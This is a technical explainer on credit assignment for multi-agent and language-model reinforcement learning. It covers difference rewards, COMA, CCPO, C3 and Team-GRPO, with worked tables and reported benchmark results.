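The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so any action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount, whichever default action is used. This also makes the term a valid baseline for agent i in policy-gradient training, as long as the teammates chose their actions without seeing agent i's.

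If teammates do react to the agent's action, holding their reactions fixed would make the subtracted term depend on that action. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* avoids this by setting the agent and everything it affected to zero. The resulting situation may be physically impossible, but it is the same whatever the agent did, so the credit stays aligned with the team's reward.

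Difference rewards have two practical drawbacks. They require an extra simulation for each agent, and a sensible default action can be hard to find. For example, a soldier in a battle simulation has no neutral action, since standing still under fire is a bad choice.

### COMA averages over the agent's own actions

Tumer and Wolpert also proposed subtracting the average result over the agent's possible actions, which they called the "Aristocrat Utility". They tested both versions on a set of 100 faulty measuring devices. One agent per device decided whether to include it, and the team tried to bring the average error of the included devices as close to zero as possible. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, agents trained on the team's result had difficulty learning, and agents that used the Aristocrat Utility did best. With 1,000 devices, they outperformed a simple greedy search by a factor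 of twenty. These agents estimated the payoff of each action instead of following a policy gradient.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought the averaged comparison into policy-gradient training. Their method, COMA, gives agent i the advantage

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σₐ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, a))

Q(s, u) is the expected return if the team takes the joint action u in state s and every agent then follows its current policy. The history hᵢ contains what agent i has seen and done so far. The sum replaces agent i's action with a fresh draw from its policy and keeps its teammates' actions at that step fixed, so developers don't have to choose a default action.

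The average depends on the agent's policy. This creates a circularity for methods that learn action values, because the policy and the agent's reward determine each other. Foerster and colleagues point out that COMA avoids this problem because the baseline's expected contribution to the policy gradient is zero.

COMA estimates Q with a central critic instead of running extra simulations. During training, the critic receives the full state and every agent's action, while each agent acts only on its own observations. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each action open to agent i. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs, compared with 100,000 if it had one for every joint action. If the critic's estimates are less accurate for some actions than others, they can still bias the update, because COMA also uses the critic's estimate for the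 action the agent took.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and had a narrow field of view. Teams were three marines, five marines, five wraiths, or two dragoons and three zealots. COMA significantly improved average performance over other multi-agent methods with critics. Its best agents were competitive with the leading centralized controllers of the time, which had access to the full state.

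Foerster and colleagues also tested an alternative that kept the central critic but subtracted V(s), the expected return when the whole team draws new actions. With this baseline, an agent's credit still includes the effect of its teammates' good or bad choices at that step. COMA outperformed this version too, which suggests that holding those choices fixed helped.

### When either agent could have done the job

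Suppose a server has crashed and either of two agents can restart it. Each acts with probability 0.5, without seeing what the other does, and the team earns 1 if at least one acts. The average reward is 0.75. The table shows agent 1's credit under each method:

| What happened | Team reward | Shared reward minus 0.75 | Default "do nothing" | Default "act" | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
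| Only agent 1 acts | 1 | +0.25 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Only agent 2 acts | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither acts | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

If both agents restart the server, difference rewards and COMA give each agent zero credit, because the other would have restarted it. If only agent 1 acts, difference rewards, which compare its action with doing nothing, give it +1. COMA gives it +0.5, because an action resampled from its policy would have restarted the server half the time. If only agent 2 acts, the shared reward reinforces agent 1's idling, while difference rewards and COMA give agent 1 zero credit.

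The default determines which episodes give the agent a learning signal. With "do nothing" as the default, agent 1 gets credit when it alone restores the server, but no blame when neither agent acts and the server stays down. With "act" as the default, it gets no credit in the first case and full blame in the second. The average update is the same because acting earns 0.5 more than idling on average in every column.

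If one logit controls agent 1's choice, COMA's updates have half the variance of updates from the shared reward, while updates from either fixed default have 1.5 times the variance. A fixed default is more useful in large teams, where teammates cause most of the variance.

Now suppose the restart needs both agents, like a safe with two keys. The average reward is then 0.25:

| What happened | Team reward | Shared reward minus 0.25 | Default "do nothing" | Default "act" | COMA |
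|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both act | 1 | +0.75 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Only agent 1 acts | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 acts | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Neither acts | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both act, each agent now gets a credit of +1 against the "do nothing" baseline, for a total of 2 on a team reward of 1. In the either-agent task, the credits for the same joint action totaled 0. Each credit therefore measures how much one agent's choice mattered given what the other did, rather than that agent's share of the reward.

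The shared reward also penalizes agent 1 for doing its part while agent 2 is idle. COMA gives agent 1 an advantage of zero in that case and penalizes only the idle agent.

None of these baselines removes a real incentive to idle. In the either-agent task, if agent 2 acts 99% of the time, agent 1's choice matters in only one episode in a hundred. If acting also reduces the team's reward by 0.1, agent 1 learns to idle, which is the best policy under that reward. A developer who wants both agents to remain capable has to reward that separately.

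In the two-key task, the same 0.1 penalty for acting can leave the team stuck with a poor result. If each agent acts only 1% of the time, acting raises the expected reward by just 0.01, so both agents learn to idle. If both always acted, the team would earn 0.8. Tumer and Wolpert note more generally that a team can reach a position that no agent can improve by changing alone, even though a joint change would improve it. Comparisons that change one agent at a time cannot reveal the better position.

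### Separate averages for agents in a language-model team

In a team of language models, an action can be a whole message that the other models read. MAGRPO, a 2025 method, has the team attempt a task several times, compares the attempts' scores, and gives every message in an attempt the same advantage.

*Dr. MAS* (2026) keeps the shared reward but computes a separate average and standard deviation for each agent. Suppose a coordinator answers a question alone in four of eight attempts and is right every time. In the other four it gets stuck and calls a specialist, and only one of those attempts succeeds. Measured against the average over all eight attempts, 0.625, the specialist's success gets +0.375 and each of its three failures gets −0.625, so training mostly discourages whatever the specialist writes. Measured against the specialist's own average, 0.25, the success gets +0.75 and each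 failure gets −0.25.

Apart from scale, both baselines give the specialist the same average update, because neither favours one of its messages over another. But the team-wide average makes the specialist's advantages negative overall and makes them reflect the difficulty of the attempts it joins.

In the *Dr. MAS* experiments, training with the team-wide mean and standard deviation was unstable and slow to improve. Replacing either one with the agent's own value made training smoother, and replacing both gave the most stable training and the best final performance. With one Qwen3-8B model playing every role, *Dr. MAS* also outscored Stronger-MAS, another multi-agent training method, by 54.8% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, 39.4% to 35.2% on AIME 2025, and 59.3% to 56.8% on OlympiadBench. That comparison involves two complete training methods, so the experiments that changed only the normalization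 are better evidence about the baseline.

Separate averages do not stop free-riding. The commenter whose remarks never matter would still get a positive advantage after every success.

### CCPO removes an agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tackle free-riding by comparing the team's result with its result without one agent. Their method, CCPO, trains a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. For each problem, the team makes four attempts together, and the Solver makes four more without the Thinker. The Thinker's raw credit for attempt j is

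Δⱼ = reward of joint attempt j − reward of solo attempt j

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the Thinker gets +1 when only the joint attempt succeeds, −1 when only the solo attempt succeeds, and 0 when both have the same result. The solo attempt does not depend on the Thinker's message, so its reward is a valid baseline.

Removing the Solver would leave no final answer, so CCPO cannot compare the team's results with and without it. The Solver's score instead combines the joint and solo rewards, with more weight on the joint reward if the Thinker has helped in the past.

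According to Li and colleagues, a redundant Thinker gets no undeserved positive update because its raw credit is zero. But CCPO then processes the raw credits further. It rescales them, limits extreme values, subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The last two steps can turn a zero into a positive advantage:

| Joint attempts | Solo attempts | Raw credits | Final advantages |
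|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pass, 1 fails | All pass | 0, 0, 0, −1 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 3 pass, 1 fails | All fail | +1, +1, +1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| All pass | 3 pass, 1 fails | 0, 0, 0, +1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The advantages are identical in both rows, even though the Thinker is redundant at best in the first and essential in the second. The shared reward would also give these advantages after the same normalization. The solo results cancel here for the same reason that RLP's reference score does.

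The third row shows how the solo attempts can add noise. All four of the Thinker's messages led to correct answers, but one got a large positive advantage because CCPO happened to pair it with the failed solo attempt. CCPO samples the solo attempts independently, so the pairing contains no information about which message was better.

Li and colleagues trained the teams on 7,500 problems from MATH. With GRPO as the training algorithm, they obtained these accuracies on the 500-problem MATH500 test and on AMC23, a smaller competition set:

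| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Across all the benchmarks, CCPO scored higher than the shared reward in 13 of the 18 comparisons that used GRPO as the training algorithm. With GSPO, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500 for OLMo 3 7B, while the shared reward scored 87.0%. All of these are single runs, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo attempts. Since normalization cancels much of the Thinker's comparison, any real gain may come from the Solver's training signal or from the extra attempts.

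The trained teams make some use of the Thinker. When Li and colleagues removed it at test time, MATH500 accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points in the three teams they tested.

### C3 replaces one message

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the message it sent. Suppose a Reasoner writes plan A or plan B with equal probability, and an Actor then solves the problem 90% of the time with plan A, 70% with plan B and 50% with no plan. If the baseline is the success rate with no plan, plan A's credit is +0.4 and plan B's is +0.2. If the baseline is the average success rate with the Reasoner's plans, 80%, the credits are +0.1 and −0.1. Both credits are 0.3 higher with the no-plan baseline because they include the value of having an average plan instead of none.

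Chen and colleagues call this offset a bias because more runs do not remove it from the estimated credit. The offset makes credits hard to compare between agents, but it does not bias the average policy update, because it is the same for every message. In a small sample, the offset still makes training reinforce the weaker plan B each time that plan appears. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar effect when training reinforced a useless rephrasing step.

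They measured the offset by removing the Reasoner from a three-agent team on 150 MATH500 problems. They then selected 52 of these problems where the choice of plan strongly affected the final answer and different plans had different estimated success rates. The average offset on these 52 was only +0.02, but the middle half of the offsets ranged from −0.08 to +0.19. Each estimate comes from a limited number of runs, so part of that range is sampling noise.

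Their own method, C3, stops the team just before one agent writes its message and samples several alternative messages from that agent. For each alternative, the rest of the team finishes the task one or more times. Each message's credit is its leave-one-out advantage over the other messages that share the same history.

In the main training experiment, the Reasoner wrote two plans per problem and the Actor wrote four answers to each plan. Suppose three answers succeed with plan A and one succeeds with plan B:

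| Message | Comparison | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.75 − 0.25 | +0.50 |
| Plan B | 0.25 − 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Correct answer after plan A | 1 − 2/3 | +0.33 |
| Wrong answer after plan A | 0 − 1 | −1.00 |
| Correct answer after plan B | 1 − 0 | +1.00 |
| Wrong answer after plan B | 0 − 1/3 | −0.33 |

The Actor gets more credit for succeeding with the poor plan than with the good one. If the whole attempt shared a single advantage, a correct answer under plan B would also make plan B more likely.

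COMA keeps the teammates' actions at the current step fixed, which makes sense when all agents act at once. In C3's teams, later agents read the message and can respond to each alternative. If C3 kept the Actor's answer fixed while changing the plan, the result would never change and every plan would get zero credit. C3 also draws new random samples in each rerun, so the comparison does not depend on the luck of the original attempt.

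### What the record must contain

According to Chen and colleagues, C3's credit is correct on average if the system records and restores everything that affects the later steps, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. The system can instead redraw a random input from the correct distribution, which adds noise but no bias. If something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn, the credit is not guaranteed to be correct on average.

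Suppose an agent books the last seat on a flight. Restoring the conversation does not restore the seat, so an alternative message would be tested in a different situation from the original. This problem did not arise in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because each agent's input consisted entirely of recorded text.

### How reliable the credit is

To check C3's estimates, Chen and colleagues had a Reasoner write four plans for each of 100 problems, then ranked the plans by average reward over 16 new runs each as a reference. C3's rankings, based on four runs per plan, had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 means identical rankings. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29. Two separate 16-run references had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 agreed with the reference nearly as well as a second 16-run ranking did.

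Ties left some problems without a ranking, so these averages cover slightly different sets of problems. On the 75 problems that had a ranking from C3 and both references, the averages were 0.70 for C3 and 0.76 for the two references.

The critic was a small text encoder trained on 400 problems with four plans each. Training it on up to four times as many runs did not close the gap, but a larger critic might do better. The critic also needs no runs at the decision it evaluates, while C3 used 16.

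C3 works less well when a message has little effect on the outcome. Chen and colleagues split each message's four runs into two halves and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. They tested only the opening message of each workflow:

| Workflow | Messages | Agreement between halves | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
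| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents alternating | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The noise in a credit depends on the number of runs and how much their results vary, not directly on the number of agents. It roughly doubled from the two-agent chain to the ten-agent chain, while the variance of the messages' true values fell by a factor of about 25. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so its alternative messages lead to almost the same success rates. By these figures, each of its messages would need about 65 runs for the noise in its average to be as small as the true differences, compared with one or two runs in the two-agent chain.

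### Training results and costs

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as a Reasoner–Actor team with C3, MAGRPO and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO with a central critic. Each method used eight final answers per problem, and each message could contain at most 512 tokens. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
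| MAPPO | 69.3% | 3.3% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

C3 outscored MAGRPO by 8.3 percentage points on MATH500, a highly significant difference (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 9.1). Its differences from MAGRPO on the other benchmarks were not significant.

The MATH500 gap almost disappeared when messages could contain 2,048 tokens. The model scored 88.5% before training, 88.9% with MAPPO and 89.5% with C3. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training became unstable and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. The untrained model's 88.5% is higher than any score under the 512-token limit, so much of C3's earlier lead may reflect how well each method taught the team to answer briefly. C3 kept a clearer lead on AMC23, scoring 81.1% against MAPPO's 78.3%, but this setting used only one trained model per method.

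C3 used fewer training tokens despite its reruns because it reuses earlier messages. For each problem, it generates two plans and four answers to each plan, for a total of 10 messages. Eight separate attempts by a two-agent team require eight plans and eight answers, or 16 messages. In the longer setting, C3 used 120 million tokens, compared with 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for MAGRPO.

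The computation required rises quickly if developers want a separate estimate for every message in a long task. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 works up to May 2026 and found that only C3 estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. According to company figures cited in the survey, Kimi K2.6 coordinates up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. Testing four alternatives at each of those steps, with four runs per alternative, would take 64,000 partial reruns of a single task.

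## When an answer's reward depends on the other answers

A grader that scores each response separately gives ten copies of a good joke as much reward as ten different good jokes. Developers who want variety therefore make each response's reward depend partly on the other responses in its group.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply a response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If a model writes four jokes and two use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score. The remaining jokes keep their full scores. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, reduce a response's reward when its answer is common in the group.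 *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) applies a similar penalty to stories that share a genre, style or tone.

Other rewards are designed to produce a particular mix of answers, such as the spread of opinion in a country. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. Their reward is higher for outcomes that the rest of the group produces less often than the target requires. Training with it lowered the probability of heads to 4%.

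### Why the group mean stops being neutral

The other responses' rewards are a valid baseline only if the response being judged does not affect them, and a bonus for differing from the other responses violates that condition.

Suppose a model names a city eight times, and each answer's reward is the fraction of the other seven answers that differ from it. If seven answers are Paris and one is Lima, the Lima answer gets a reward of 1 and each Paris answer gets 1/7. The group's total reward is 2, but it would be 0 if all eight answers were Paris. The leave-one-out baseline for the Lima answer is the average reward of the Paris answers, which is 1/7 instead of 0 because of the Lima answer. Its advantage is therefore 6/7, only three-sevenths of the 2 it added to the group's total.

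*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training that rewards the best of K attempts. There, a response's credit is the amount by which it beats the best of K − 1 others. A very good response lowers the credit of the rest of the group, so the others' average credit is too low a baseline for that response.

Anschel and colleagues argue that the update stays unbiased when a response's reward depends on the other responses, as long as the reward formula does not contain the policy's parameters. Under that condition, the algorithm does not need to differentiate the reward, but the other responses' rewards can still depend on the response being judged.

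### The α identity

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what the group mean does to the objective. For a group of K responses, let own(y) be the average reward of response y, and let others(y) be the average total reward of the K − 1 other responses when y is in the group. Apart from scale, the average update gives y the weight

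own(y) + α × others(y)

and the choice of baseline sets α.

If the goal is to maximize the group's average reward, a response's effect on the others' rewards matters as much as its own reward, so α = 1. With no baseline, or one computed from other prompts, each response's weight comes from its own reward alone, so α = 0. The leave-one-out baseline subtracts the others' total reward divided by K − 1, so α = −1/(K − 1). The group mean gives the same α because its advantages differ from the leave-one-out advantages only in scale. With ordinary rewards, others(y) is the same for every y, so α has no effect.

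When α is negative, training favours responses that lower the others' rewards. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. They accept that a developer might prefer α = 0, which leaves out a response's effect on the others, but they see no reason to want a negative α.

The identity also explains why giving the whole group a single score teaches the model nothing. In that case, others(y) is K − 1 times own(y), and the two terms cancel. Arabi and colleagues split 256 responses into four subgroups and compared the subgroups' scores, but this did not lower the error.

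For a bonus based on differences between pairs, a response adds as much to the others' total as to its own reward, as Lima did. The group objective therefore counts the bonus twice, while training with the group mean counts it 1 − 1/(K − 1) times. The surviving share is (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)):

| Group size | α with the group mean | Share of the bonus that survives | Multiplier that restores the bonus |
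|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 | None |
| 4 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 8 | −1/7 | 3/7 | 7/3 |
| 32 | −1/31 | 15/31 | 31/15 |
| Very large | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

Training without a baseline keeps half of the bonus at every group size, so larger groups only bring training with a group-mean baseline closer to that result.

A weakened bonus can still produce an even spread of answers. Anschel and colleagues trained models, using groups of 32, to pick one item from a list of equally valid ones, and the models learned to pick almost uniformly. When every valid answer has the same quality, an even spread is the best policy for any positive bonus, so halving the bonus does not change where training ends up.

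### Two samples per prompt

With two responses, the distance between them is the same for both, and subtracting one reward from the other can remove the bonus completely. Gao and colleagues use the reward q(1 + λd), where q is quality, d is the distance to the other response and λ sets the strength of the bonus. With λ = 2:

| Pair of responses | Rewards | Group-mean advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, both of quality 0.8 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 0 and 0 |
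| The same answer twice, quality 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Different answers of quality 0.9 and 0.7 | 2.7 and 2.1 | +0.3 and −0.3 |
| Nearly identical answers of quality 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.7 | +0.1 and −0.1 |

Two different good answers get the same advantages as one good answer given twice. When the answers differ in quality, the distance between them only multiplies the quality gap, so training discourages the weaker answer three times as strongly for being different. Raising λ makes this worse.

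### Crediting what a response adds to the group

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which sets α to 1 with the advantage

Aₖ = K × (average reward of the group − average reward of the group without response k)

The second average uses the other responses' rewards, recomputed without response k. This is a difference reward applied to several samples from one model. The recomputed average does not depend on response k, so it is a valid baseline.

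Suppose each of three responses has a reward equal to its quality plus the fraction of the other responses that differ from it. Two are copies of an answer with quality 1, and the third is a different answer with quality 0.5. All three rewards are 1.5, so their group-mean advantages are zero. We could instead compute each advantage as three times the difference between the group's mean reward with and without that response. Without one of the copies, the mean would be 1.75, so each copy's advantage is 3 × (1.5 − 1.75) = −0.75. Without the different answer, the mean would be 1, so its advantage is 3 × (1.5 − 1) = +1.5.

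In a group of two, removing one response leaves only one, so there is no pairwise distance to compute. In that case, Team-GRPO subtracts an estimate based on the other response and the rest of the batch. The method needs no extra model calls when rewards are built from pairwise distances, but a judge that scores the group as a whole must make K additional judgments.

Several earlier methods apply the same idea to particular rewards. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) credits a response by how much it raises the best score in a set. Takashiro and colleagues add a baseline that recalculates every other response's credit without the response being judged. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this baseline cut gradient variance by an average of 77%.

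*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores each set of responses by multiplying its average correctness by the diversity of its reasoning strategies. Each response gets the average advantage of the sets that contain it, so an incorrect response that tries a new strategy can still get a positive advantage. The method has to sample more responses than a set contains, so it can't be used when the set is the whole group.

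### Predicted and observed end points

The identity predicts where training should stop. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction with the model Qwen3.5-9B on prompts with four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response also earned a bonus equal to the share of the other responses that chose a different option. The last column is calculated from the predicted probabilities.

| Baseline | Group size | Predicted probabilities | Probabilities after training | Average reward at the predicted end point |
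|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 2 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Group mean | 4 | 87.5%, 12.5%, 0, 0 | 87.8%, 12.2%, 0, 0 | 1.16 |
| Group mean | 8 | 79.2%, 20.8%, 0, 0 | 79.7%, 20.3%, 0, 0 | 1.23 |
| None from the group | 2 | 75%, 25%, 0, 0 | 75.8%, 24.2%, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 53.7%, 28.7%, 13.8%, 3.7% | 54.1%, 28.5%, 13.6%, 3.8% | 1.32 |

At an end point, every option still in use has the same combined value. With no group baseline, the best option is worth 1 plus a bonus of 0.25, and the second is worth 0.5 plus 0.75, so both total 1.25. The third would total only 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so it disappears.

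In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact formula, the absolute differences between the predicted and trained probabilities summed to at most 0.018. With groups of two, training with the group mean as the baseline put all the probability on the best option, even when the bonus was five times as large. These tests match the theory's assumptions closely because the policy is four probabilities that the researchers can read directly.

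### Matching the spread of human opinion

GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the distribution of answers to them in many countries. Gao and colleagues had the model answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Each answer's reward was twice the share of that country's respondents who chose it, minus the share of the other responses in the group that matched it. The group's average reward is highest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the country's.

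With two samples, a match lowers both responses' rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty for repetition. Only the reward for popularity remains, so training favours the majority answer. The third column applies the theory to a question on which people split 60/40. Error is the sum of squared differences between the model's distribution and the country's, measured on new questions after 200 training steps.

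| Method | Samples per question | Predicted end point for a 60/40 split | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.197 |
| Group mean | 2 | 100/0 | 0.491 |
| Group mean | 4 | 80/20 | 0.181 |
| Group mean | 8 | 73/27 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 2 | 70/30 | 0.131 |
| Arabi and colleagues, with the group mean | 4 | 65/35 | 0.096 |
| Arabi and colleagues, with the group mean | 8 | 62/38 | 0.073 |
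| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60/40 | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 60/40 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 60/40 | 0.077 |

After training with the group mean on pairs, the model gave the same answer in at least 90% of its samples on 97% of the test items. Dividing by the group's spread did not help, and the error was 0.508. Averaging over all pairs in the group, as Orney and colleagues do, gave an error of 0.078 with four samples and 0.074 with eight, about the same as Team-GRPO.

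Arabi and colleagues' reward doubles the penalty for repetition, which would be correct if GRPO did not then subtract the group mean. They proved that the subtraction adds a push toward fewer outcomes, with strength 1/K, where K is the group size. This effect is small in their experiments with groups of 64, where it moves the end point by at most 1.6 percentage points in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes).

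### Diversity in open-ended answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) collects prompts that people would answer in many different ways. A classifier sorts ten responses to a prompt into groups that a user would regard as equivalent, and the number of groups is the "distinct" score. The "utility" score counts the quality of each new answer, gives nothing for repeats, and puts less weight on later responses. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs.

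Gao and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 4,000 other user prompts with the reward q(1 + λd), where λ = 2 and d is averaged over the other responses in the group. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Group size | Utility | Distinct answers in ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| Group mean | 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
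| Team-GRPO | 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| Group mean | 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

The group-mean model produced better single answers, so a developer who tested one response per prompt would prefer it. When asked for a random prime below 50, the group-mean model chose 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. Raising λ from 0.25 to 2 made the group-mean model's responses more alike, as the theory predicts for pairs. Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a separate judge on 100 of the prompts, also gave Team-GRPO higher utility at both group sizes.

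Li and colleagues had reported better results with the group mean and groups of eight. Their method, DARLING, raised the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench from 5.28 to 5.49 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while training on quality alone lowered it to 2.08. For a 70-billion-parameter model, DARLING raised the number from 2.95 to 4.26.

The difference probably comes from the reward as well as the models. DARLING multiplies quality directly by distinctness, so a response that repeats all the others earns nothing, whereas under q(1 + λd) it keeps its full quality score. For a reward like DARLING's, Gao and colleagues calculated that the group mean reaches 93% of Team-GRPO's objective with groups of eight and 0% with groups of two.

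### When a larger bonus is enough

A developer can sometimes keep the group mean and increase the bonus. If the bonus is added to quality and is the same for both answers in a pair, multiplying it by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2) restores the correct average update for groups of K answers. In the four-option experiment, tripling the bonus with groups of four brought the group-mean policy to almost the same end point as Team-GRPO. No multiplier works for groups of two, because subtracting the group mean cancels the bonus exactly.

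When the bonus depends on each response's own quality, as in q(1 + λd), no single multiplier is exactly right. The best setting Gao and colleagues found still reached 89% of Team-GRPO's objective with groups of four and 96% with groups of eight, but only 11% with groups of two. The case for Team-GRPO is therefore strongest when a developer can generate only two responses per prompt.

Team-GRPO's updates are also noisier. In an example that Gao and colleagues calculated exactly, the variance of these updates was 5.3 times that of leave-one-out updates for groups of three, and 1.1 to 2.1 times for the larger groups they tested. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but does not correct the group mean's bias. The paper is a recent preprint, and all of its language-model training used the same 9-billion-parameter model, so the size of the gains with other models is uncertain.

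## Comparisons that hold luck fixed

Suppose a search agent has to name the president in the year a bank was founded. It answers correctly 60% of the time after looking up the year with a precise query, and 50% of the time after using a vague one. It uses each query half the time, so its average reward is 0.55. In one episode it picks the precise query and finds the year, but then happens to answer from memory instead of searching again, and names the wrong president. The reward is 0, so the precise query gets an advantage of −0.55, even though it was the better choice.

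Over many episodes, the credit for the precise query still averages 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.55 = +0.05. In a same-luck comparison, we instead check whether the vague query would also have failed in this episode. If so, the choice of query made no difference and should get no negative credit.

### Splitting a return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second player called "nature". Like the agent's actions, nature's moves have advantages. The advantage of a move to state s′ is

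B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

which measures how much better s′ is than the average state that follows action a. The return of any episode is then

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

The first term is the average return from the starting state, the A terms are the agent's skill, and the B terms are luck.

One test problem works roughly like this. The agent chooses "up" for a reward of 1 or "down" for 0, and a fair coin flip then adds 1 or 0. If the agent picks each action half the time, its average return is 1.

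| Action | Coin | Return | Average | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Heads | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Up | Tails | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Down | Heads | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Down | Tails | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second and third episodes have the same return, so the ordinary advantage, which is return minus average, is zero in both. Subtracting the luck as well gives the correct credit in all four episodes.

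Pan and Schölkopf estimate A and B together by fitting this equation to recorded episodes. The equation holds no matter which policy produced the episode, so the method can learn from old data without correcting for the difference between policies. The B values must average to zero over the possible next states, so the algorithm has to know how likely each state is. They train a separate model of the environment to estimate these probabilities, and they name the extra computation and tuning as the method's main limitation.

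Tests of the method used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. In the games without randomness, leaving out B made little difference. In the random games, estimating both A and B gave the highest scores, estimating only A gave lower ones, and estimating neither gave the lowest.

For a model that only writes text, B is always zero, because each token fully determines the next state. All the variation comes from the model's sampling, and this split counts an unlucky word as poor skill at the step where it occurs. But when we ask how much credit an earlier step deserves, the model's later choices are also chance, as Mesnard and colleagues note. Holding luck fixed for the precise query therefore means holding fixed the randomness in how the model samples every token after that step.

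### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the outcome to judge how much an action mattered. Mesnard and colleagues show that it is a special case of a more general formula. In one version, the weight on an action is

(1 − π(a | x) / P(a | x, G)) × G

Here P(a | x, G) is the probability that the agent took action a, given that the episode ended with return G. If an action is more common among successes than overall, it probably helped.

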